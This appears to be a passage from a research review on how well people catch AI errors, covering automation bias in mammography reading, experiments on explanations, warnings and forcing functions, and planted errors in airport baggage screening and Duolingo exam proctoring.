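| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the grades right when the suggestion was wrong. These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because the radiologists would presumably have scored lower than the middle column shows if they had worked without correct suggestions. A wrong grade doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

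A grade is harder to check than a mark because it doesn't point to anything in the image. In another experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI grades, and then with AI grades and heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the grades by one category. With heatmaps, the share of shifted grades that misled the least experienced readers fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. Heatmaps came last for everyone, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Pesapane also warns that a heatmap shows which areas influenced the AI but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

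Some of this deference has little to do with AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists acted as second readers after either a human or an AI, and they were roughly twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion if it came from the AI. That AI flagged healthy breasts more often than the human first readers did, so a larger share of its errors may have been false marks, which radiologists are used to dismissing.

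### Missing marks and false marks

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how radiologists respond to a modern AI's mistakes. Ten readers from the British NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with marks from Lunit's commercial software. The software had missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked healthy tissue in 14 others. An eye tracker recorded where the readers looked.

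With AI, the readers were worse at detecting cancers that the software missed, and their median sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71% to 39%. But they were better at recognizing that women with false marks were healthy, and specificity for these women rose from 21% to 39%.

A false mark is easier to catch than a missed cancer because it shows the reader where to look. The reader can compare that spot with the other breast or an earlier mammogram and decide whether the mark is right. When the software misses a cancer, the reader can catch the error only by searching the whole image as carefully as they would without the software. They would have to do this for every unmarked mammogram, because nothing on the screen distinguishes the few with a missed cancer from the many healthy ones.

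People don't always check a false alert, even when they can. The students in Skitka's study followed most of the wrong prompts, although they could see the gauges. The students' aid was nearly always right, whereas nearly all the marks a radiologist sees in screening are false. Radiologists have had years of practice at dismissing marks but very little at doubting an unmarked image.

The rise in specificity is surprising, since a mark on healthy tissue should, if anything, make a reader more likely to recall the woman. The suspicion scores shown with the marks probably explain part of it. Scores ran from 0 to 100, and the software displayed every mark that scored 10 or more. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows the mammogram of a healthy woman with two marks scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something for recall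 without AI, but only two did so with it. A reader who is already worried about a spot may well find a score of 35 reassuring, so some of the study's "false alarms" were closer to weak advice not to recall.

The two results may also have a common cause. With AI, the readers recalled fewer women of both kinds, as they would if they had simply become more reluctant to recall anyone. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found the same pattern in a larger set of cases, also with Lunit's software. Three Swedish breast radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and at least six weeks later with it. Two of them read each mammogram separately and discussed any that either had flagged. The software's threshold for a positive result matched the average radiologist's in ordinary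 screening. The table includes other radiologists' decisions from the women's original screening. The values of d′ and c are again rough estimates from overall rates.

| Who decided | Women with cancer recalled | Women without cancer recalled | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists | 61% | 2% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 33% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
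| Software alone (flags, not recalls) | 69% | 4% | 2.2 | 0.6 |

With AI, the study radiologists were better at telling cancers from healthy tissue but found fewer cancers. They found 16 additional cancers but missed 39 that they had found without AI, because their threshold for recall moved towards the software's. This might be a reasonable trade-off in ordinary screening, since recalling a third of healthy women would be intolerable.

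With the AI's information, individual readers withdrew 168 of their earlier suspicions and added only six new ones. Of the withdrawn suspicions, 57 concerned women who had cancer. Nearly all the withdrawals involved findings the reader had given the lowest suspicious grade. Readers also withdrew correct suspicions more often when the signs were subtle, such as a slight distortion of the tissue, than when they had seen calcium deposits.

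These figures don't show whether the readers saw the same spot again and dismissed it or never looked at it properly the second time. Alberdi and colleagues faced the same uncertainty with older CAD. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' readers probably searched less with AI, since they took 13 seconds per mammogram instead of 21. Taib and colleagues, quoted by Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, also blame reduced search effort. But their readers made only slightly fewer eye fixations on the mammograms with missed cancers, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. So small a change alone is unlikely to explain a 32-point fall in sensitivity. Some readers presumably looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless, although the number of fixations on the whole image can't confirm this.

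A designer would respond differently to each cause. Search-first might restore the search, and a record of the reader's first decision would make it harder to drop a suspicion without noticing. To catch suspicions dropped only because there is no mark, the software could ask for a reason whenever a reader withdraws one. No study described here has tested this prompt, and it might lead readers to record fewer suspicions.

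Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers set their software to miss fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. They also advise against increasing the number of marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases without marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. For any given algorithm, these aims conflict, because lowering the threshold for displaying a mark catches more cancers but also produces more false marks.

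*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports a trial in live screening in which the software flagged 1,345 mammograms, 12.4% of the total, for an additional review by senior readers. They dismissed 1,290 of the flags, so they were clearly willing to overrule the AI when it had flagged something. They recalled the other 55 women and found 11 cancers. That is about 120 reviews per cancer, or roughly two hours' work at the usual 59 seconds per reading. In a simulation, a higher threshold cut the number of reviews to 896 and kept ten of the 11 cancers. The extra review did not help find cancers that both the routine readers and the software had missed.

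The effect in Taib and colleagues' study may differ in size in ordinary screening. The software was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, the readers had little experience with AI, and all of them read without AI first. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal that needs confirming. The effect could also be larger in a clinic where the software rarely fails, because readers who see it fail nearly half the time might learn to distrust it. In an editorial on the study, quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers may overlook a change in the AI's performance after an update. She recommends that each hospital regularly test the software on its own set of cases.

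### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence that AI improves breast screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. The final results, published in The Lancet in January 2026, include interval cancers, which are found between screenings after a mammogram that led to no diagnosis. The interval cancer rates in the table come from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), and the other figures come from Sánchez.

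| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. According to EMJ's *AI-Supported Mammograms Favourable to Double Reading*, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. If a tenth of the mammograms get two readings and the others get one, the number of readings falls by 45% compared with reading every mammogram twice, close to the saving in the trial. The radiologists saw the score, along with marks on mammograms that scored 8 or more.

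The trial's main aim was to show that AI did not increase the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly ruled out an increase of that size. The lower rate with AI could easily have been chance, and the researchers told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the study was too small to show superiority on this measure. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the additional cancers would never have caused harm.

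These results are good for women and for overworked radiologists, but they do not show that readers catch the AI's errors. The software's scores determine which mammograms get a second reader. If a mammogram with cancer gets a low score, only one radiologist reads it, and that radiologist sees a reassuring number.

As with older CAD, gains on other cancers can hide such losses in the average. The figures below are invented, but their totals match the trial's sensitivities, rounded to whole numbers.

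| | 85 cancers with a score of 10 | 15 cancers with a lower score | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard double reading | 66 found | 8 found | 74 of 100 |
| AI-supported reading | 77 found | 4 found | 81 of 100 |

In this example, screening improves while the catch rate for cancers that the software underrates falls by half. The real figures could be better or worse.

Sorting also changes how often a reader sees a cancer. In the example, if about 7 women in 1,000 have cancer, the group with a score of 10 contains nearly 60 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, and the lower-scoring group contains about one. A radiologist who knows the score has good reason to demand stronger evidence before recalling a woman from the lower-scoring group. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues saw the opposite effect in a study where half of the women had cancer. Even without AI, their radiologists recalled far more women,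 with and without cancer, than the original radiologists had.

Researchers could probably use the trial's data to estimate how many underrated cancers readers catch. They could run the same software on the mammograms from the standard group, whose readers never saw its scores, and then compare how many of the cancers scored below 10 the radiologists found in each group. If the software underrates 15% of cancers, each group would have more than 50 of them, enough to detect a large fall in the catch rate. The comparison would mix the effect of losing the second reader with the effect of seeing a low score. To separate the two, researchers would need a new trial that hides the score from some of the single readers.

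## Explanations, warnings and forced independent judgment in decision experiments

The radiologists in the MASAI trial saw a risk score and marks, but no reasons for either. Researchers in "explainable AI" try to supply reasons, partly in the hope that a person who sees a bad reason will reject the answer. Most experiments that test this hope use paid online participants and simple tasks. These experiments are a poor guide to how many errors a radiologist or a programmer would catch, but they let researchers plant wrong answers and change one feature of the screen at a time.

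### Reasons that increase agreement

In early experiments, people who had an AI and its explanations usually did better than people alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone did better still in the experiments they reviewed. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When an AI is that much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often, even an explanation with no content, will raise their scores.

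Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. Everyone who had the AI saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw reasons, given as highlighted words in the reviews or a short argument for the logic questions. After each item, participants found out whether they were right.

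On all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but showing them reasons for the AI's answers did not measurably improve their accuracy further. Participants judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence figure, and 88% when they also saw reasons. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, the reasons made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The reasons seem to have made people more reluctant to reject the AI's answers without making them better at telling which ones were wrong.

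The book reviews were a partial exception, since reasons raised accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5%. People working alone got most of those reviews right, so participants may have noticed the AI's mistakes early and become wary.

The confidence figure was hard to improve on because it was already a good guide to where the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues split each set of 50 reviews at the AI's median confidence, and the less confident half contained seven of the AI's eight errors. Someone who carefully read only those 25 reviews could have caught all seven. A confidence figure makes errors like the eighth, which the AI made with high confidence, harder to notice.

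Written reasons can also make people agree with an AI more often when there is no right answer to check against. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, ran a field experiment with MIT Solve, a platform for social entrepreneurs, in which 228 people screened 48 entries to its 2024 global health competition. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry, and some screeners also saw its written rationale. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on subjective criteria, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. On objective criteria, the rationale made no significant difference. The 72 experts among the screeners responded much like the others.

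This experiment can't show whether the additional agreement was overreliance, because the entries had no correct verdicts. But there is little reason to think it was deserved. As Lane and colleagues point out, a language model produces its rationale by the same process as its verdict, so the rationale is a plausible argument rather than a record of how the model reached its recommendation. On objective criteria, screeners who clicked more on GPT-4's recommendations to fail an entry were more likely to override them, especially when the recommendations came with a rationale. The rationale may have given screeners a claim to check, although those who already disagreed may have clicked more for that reason.

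### Making a check cheaper than the task

People may also ignore explanations because checking one takes as much work as doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In a simplified version of this account, checking is worthwhile if

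p × q × B > C

where p is the probability that the AI is wrong, q is the probability that a check would reveal this, B is the benefit of catching the error and C is the cost of the check. An explanation can help by raising q or lowering C. If the AI rarely errs, p is small and even a fairly cheap check may not seem worth the trouble.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to that exit, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where finding the exit without help was hard, the path reduced overreliance and raised accuracy.

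The same path written out in words ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, presumably because following it through the maze took so much effort. People accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. If the AI is wrong one time in five and checking always reveals the error, checking a maze is worth 10 cents at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one.

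In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. This result has limited practical use, because software that could mark an AI's mistakes during real work would already have detected the error and could withhold the answer. The ordinary highlighted path is more realistic because people still have to find the mistake themselves.

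*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. The paper compares a good explanation with a solution to a hard computing problem. Finding a way to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match can take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

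Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It did in five, and in all five, people and AI together beat both people alone and the AI alone. In the other 24, the explanation never clearly produced that benefit. The split may be this clean partly because Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were known. The maze studies are stronger evidence because they varied the explanation directly. In those studies, the highlighted path was just as easy to verify in a small maze but didn't help there, so a check also has to save people work.

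Many tasks offer no such check. If an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend, highlighting the defendant's age and record shows what influenced the prediction but not whether it will come true. Sometimes a person can check only one of the possible answers. For example, a valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that it has none.

Explanations are more promising for factual questions. Fok and Weld note that a passage from a trusted source can let a reader confirm an answer even without the rest of the document. By this reasoning, a language model's answer should be easier to check if the interface shows the supporting sentence next to it than if it shows a paragraph of argument. A link alone probably helps less, because the reader still has to find the sentence.

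### Teachers and a mark that is plainly wrong

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) found that making evidence of an error easy to check doesn't guarantee that people will correct it. In their experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers each saw one piece of student work with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI system. The fair mark was 8 for work with four correct answers and 2 for work with only one. The teachers then gave their own mark.

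| Suggested mark of 5 was | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label added 0.30 points to the gap when the mark was too harsh (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), an increase of 22%. It made no significant difference when the mark was too lenient.

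The label's effect is small compared with the errors that teachers left uncorrected under either label. The suggested mark was three points off, and even teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 or 1.9 points from the fair mark on average, although they needed only to count the correct answers. Many were probably anchored by the suggested 5, but no group marked the same work without a suggestion, so some teachers may have disagreed with the researchers about the fair mark. The teachers also had little at stake, since no real student's grade depended on their answer.

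Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take a harsh AI mark as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weak, because they asked about the grader's ability only after the teachers had given their marks, and they report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both scenarios. Deference to harsh AI marks appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain. If those differences are real, an organisation shouldn't assume that its keenest AI users will be its best reviewers.

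### Warning people about errors

Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, told Monash Business School that it's not enough to tell people that AI can be wrong. Vicente and Matute tested whether telling them helps at all in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026). Participants played doctors deciding whether tissue samples contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI advised them on 60 samples and gave wrong advice on ten, all with the same 60-40 mix. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

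In the first experiment, each of 175 students read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, that it was right 80% of the time, or nothing about its accuracy. In the other two, some participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The last column below shows how often people made the AI's typical mistake after the AI was switched off.

| Experiment | Information about errors | Wrong advice followed | Same mistake without the AI |
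|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | None | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2 | General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% (made the mistake alone) | 6% |

People who read that an AI was "20% wrong" did not differ significantly from those who read that it was "80% correct", although Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising an AI's error rate over its accuracy. The "20% wrong" group followed wrong advice less often than people who had read nothing about accuracy, but only in the second half of the assisted samples.

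The general warning nearly halved the errors in the second experiment but had almost no effect in the third, even though the wording was the same. When the two experiments are pooled, people followed about 24% of the wrong advice with the warning and 32% without it. The warning may have a modest benefit, but an organisation could easily fail to notice it.

The third experiment also shows how much harm the advice did, because people without the AI misclassified only 4% of the samples that it got wrong. More than 80% of the people who had the AI said afterwards that they had noticed errors, so ignorance of its mistakes wasn't the main problem. In the first experiment, people who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, slightly above the true 17%, but still followed wrong advice more often than the other groups.

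The warning did not seem to make people reject good advice. In the second experiment, both groups misclassified about 6% of the equally difficult samples that the AI got right. This is encouraging, but anyone who looked properly could see the answer in this task. On harder tasks, a warning can't supply the missing evidence. The word "Verify" made no difference to Skitka's flight students, and neither did Kunar's mild warning to people reading mammograms.

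Some participants kept making the AI's mistake after the AI was removed. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from this, because the warned group in the third experiment no longer differed significantly from people who had never had the AI. But the warned group didn't differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so that experiment alone isn't conclusive. In all three experiments, however, warned participants repeated the mistake less often than unwarned ones.

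### Making people think before they see the answer

A designer who can't rely on people to heed a warning can change the order of work. A forcing function is an interface step that makes reviewers think or commit to a judgment before they can use the AI's answer. Doctors already use similar steps against hasty diagnoses, such as checklists and a pause before deciding. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three versions with AI advice:

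- **Answer first:** people chose an answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and could revise their choice.
- **Delayed advice:** people waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- **Advice on request:** people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient in 75% of meals. In the rest, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Two comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. One of them also saw the AI's confidence figure when it was low, but this made no significant difference in this experiment.

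| | No AI | Immediate advice with explanation | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions raised the catch rate from 36% to 52%. About half of the people who rejected the AI's ingredient then chose another wrong one, so only 27% got the right answer. That was more than three times the rate with immediate advice, but far below the 49% for people who had no AI advice.

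The three versions did not differ significantly from each other. This is surprising for answer-first, because people in that group had already looked at the meal and chosen an ingredient without help. If their first choices were as good as those of people without AI, about half were right, and many people must have changed a right answer to the AI's wrong one. People may not stick to their own judgment even when an interface makes them form one, as with the Swedish radiologists who withdrew correct suspicions after seeing AI results.

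Overall accuracy did not improve, because people who had to think first also seem to have rejected more good advice. Judging from the averages, they chose the right ingredient in roughly 67% of the meals the AI got right, compared with 72% for people who got immediate advice. If that loss is real, whether a forcing function improves accuracy depends on how often the AI errs. If the two effects had stayed the same and the AI had been wrong about one meal in 20, forcing functions would have lowered overall accuracy by almost four percentage points.

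Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most when the AI was wrong. The dislike was mild, although it often makes designers hesitate to use these designs. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing functions as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64), but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system again were not significant. People who have to wait 30 seconds for every decision at work may be more irritated than participants who spent fifteen minutes choosing ingredients.

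The benefits also depended on how much a person enjoys mental effort, a trait called "need for cognition" that Buçinca and colleagues measured. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of fully correct answers, including the best substitute, from 2% to 11% among people with high scores. Among people with low scores, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient to replace, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. Forcing functions therefore seem to help both groups notice an error, but fewer people go on to work out the full solution.

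A more drastic design never shows the AI's recommendation. In the word puzzle experiment by Benk and Miller, one group could explore evidence for and against a theme but got no recommendation. People who got a recommendation had a significantly lower threshold for declaring a theme present than people without AI, but this group did not. Letting people explore alternatives alongside a recommendation did not prevent the lower threshold. In two of the designs with a recommendation, people also lowered their threshold between the practice items and the test, as if they were getting used to needing less evidence.

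The advantage of hiding the verdict is uncertain. Compared with working without AI, people's threshold was 0.09 lower when they only explored evidence and 0.19 lower when they got only a recommendation. Each estimate had a standard error of about 0.06, so the difference between the two designs may be due to chance. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task were better at recognising themes but did not have a stricter threshold. However, all the participants were members of the public, so the result is weak evidence about professionals.

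### Whether adding a person helps at all

If people follow wrong advice and reject right advice, it may be better to let the AI decide alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but following a more accurate AI would produce that gain without anyone catching an error.

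Adding explanations or confidence figures made no significant difference on average. Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. When people were better, the combination of the two beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. So for every 100 reviews, they rejected four more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones. When classifying bird photos, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The AI got 27 photos in 100 wrong, and people working with it got only ten wrong, so they must have corrected at least 17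 of its 27 errors, or 63%.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, although information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although the same images can mislead both, as happened with CAD. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, even if the radiologist answers first. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist assisted by AI.

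A reviewer who is much worse at the task than the AI will probably make its decisions less accurate, and a better explanation may not prevent this. Adding a human reviewer may therefore not always be the cautious choice. An organisation that wants such a reviewer anyway should have evidence that the person catches errors that matter.

Human oversight can still be useful when the AI is more accurate. These experiments mostly score decisions by average performance, but oversight is often meant to prevent a few very harmful errors. The checker in the first section caught 20 of 50 errors and wrongly rejected 19 correct outputs, which barely changes overall accuracy. But if a missed error does ten times as much damage as a needless rejection, the checker's decisions prevent about ten times as much damage as they cause. Rejecting a correct answer is also a more serious mistake in many experiments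 than at work. When there are only two possible answers, rejecting the right one means choosing the wrong one, while a rejected report or payment may just get a second look.

The experiments may also underestimate what people could learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and reports that most of the experiments left out features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their decisions were right. Explanations were associated with better results than either people or AI alone when participants got this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. This compares different experiments, so feedback may not be the cause. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every item and still found no benefit from explanations.

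Feedback is still worth testing as part of oversight, because reviewers often get very little of it at work. Someone who wrongly rejects an AI output may hear a complaint the same day, but someone who approves a wrong one may never find out. Over time, this imbalance could teach reviewers to approve more. An organisation can correct it by planting errors in the queue and telling reviewers straight away when they miss one.

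## Planted errors in airport screening and remote exam proctoring

Planted errors give reviewers feedback and also let an organisation measure what share of errors its reviewers catch during real work, which it can't learn from ordinary records. The chemotherapy nurses faced planted errors only in a simulated clinic, but airports insert fictional weapons during real shifts, and the language-learning company Duolingo gave false alerts to exam proctors who didn't know they were being tested.

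### Fictional weapons in real bags

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of baggage and decide which bags need a search. Threat image projection is software that inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides, the software reveals that the threat was fictional and records whether the screener caught it. The hit rate on these images is related to the catch rate but not identical to it, because the screener isn't checking an AI system's output. But airports have the same measurement problem, because real bombs are far too rare to show how many a screener would miss.

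Many countries require the system. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass an image test before they return to screening.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, checked how convincing the inserted weapons are. They had 51 screeners rate 600 images containing them from a European airport where the average hit rate was 88%. The screeners considered 34% of the images unrealistic. In these, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, lay at an odd angle, or was in an implausible place, such as on top of a small purse. The problem mostly affected trays of loose items, where 65% of images looked unrealistic, compared with 8% for bags and suitcases.

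Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find. Unrealistic images could have raised that rate by at most about six points, because even if screeners caught all of them, they must also have caught about 82% of the others. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. Those figures come from different tests and shouldn't be compared closely, but the gap is a reason not to treat 88% as the chance of stopping an attacker, who can choose a weapon and a hiding place that the image library lacks.

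The hit rate is more trustworthy for comparing screeners, since those who do better on the inserted images also do better on a separate certification test.

### Why people miss rare targets

People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare, even if it looks the same. This is called the prevalence effect. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search artificial baggage images. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

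Training doesn't remove the tendency to miss rare targets. Wolfe's team later gave newly trained airport screeners five sets of X-rays, with few weapons in any set except the fourth. The screeners spotted weapons better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals also miss fake identity cards when fakes are rare.

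The leading explanation is that two thresholds change when targets are rare. People demand more evidence before saying a target is present (the decision criterion), and they tend to stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how they look directly at fewer objects and say "no" faster.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The decision criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare than when about half the images had one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Sensitivity (d′) didn't differ reliably. Small studies tended to report the biggest shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias. The true average is therefore probably below 1.8, though the direction of the shift is hardly in doubt.

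Wolfe doubts that people can overcome this by trying. He writes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that reminding yourself that the rare thing is important doesn't help. He estimates that roughly half of the cancers missed in breast screening may go unseen because cancer is rare, rather than because of a poor image or a careless radiologist.

Telling people after every image whether they were right appears to make the effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion was nearly one standard deviation larger in experiments with such feedback. Most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn how rare the targets are.

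### Frequent targets in the middle of rare ones

In 2007, Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that raised detection was breaking up long stretches of rare targets with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each image whether they had been right. People got no feedback during the long stretches, so they seem to have judged how common targets were from the bursts. The bursts also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

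*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of adding extra targets to a search task. 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which had a T. Some students also got a burst of 50 extra displays halfway through, half of them with a T. Others got 50 extra displays with a T at random points, as in threat image projection. After each extra display, the screen showed for three seconds whether there had been a T and where. Both methods helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, by similar amounts.

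False alarms stayed below 2.2%, which looks better than Wolfe's result, but the students had little opportunity for false alarms because an L is easy to tell from a T once you look at it.

Another of the experiments tested whether feedback on the extra targets mattered. Among 81 students, the hit rate on ordinary displays rose from 68.7% to 74.4% when there were extra targets, and the gain was not significantly different for students who got no feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that the extra targets work mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, partly because people can't take a planted target into account if they miss it and are never told.

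These experiments used many planted targets. In the comparison with bursts, the scattered Ts raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. An organisation with one error in 200 outputs can't plant errors nearly that densely, so it shouldn't count on a similar gain. The evidence from real work is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that hadn't. They also note that performance data from the American system are classified, so outsiders can't check whether it helps there. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Measuring the catch rate is a stronger reason to plant errors than improving it.

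### False cheating signals at Duolingo

The Duolingo English Test is an online exam whose results can affect university admissions and visas. Proctors review recordings of each session after the exam, with help from AI models that flag possible cheating. One model analyses the timing of keystrokes for signs of copy-typing, which means transcribing a text instead of composing it. It flags about 1% of people who weren't copying. A proctor has to watch the recording and accept or reject each flag.

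In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) tested whether proctors at Duolingo, where the three researchers worked, would catch an AI model's false alarms. They randomly chose 170 finished sessions in which neither the model nor the proctors had found anything wrong, added fake copy-typing signals and put the sessions into the normal review queue. The test takers already had their certified scores, so a wrong decision couldn't hurt them.

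Duolingo's proctors rejected only 50% of the fake signals. In normal operations they scored above 90% on the company's calibration measures, according to ZenML's *Engineering Human-AI Interaction for High-Stakes Exam Proctoring* (2026). Duolingo could have missed the problem for years if it had relied on those scores.

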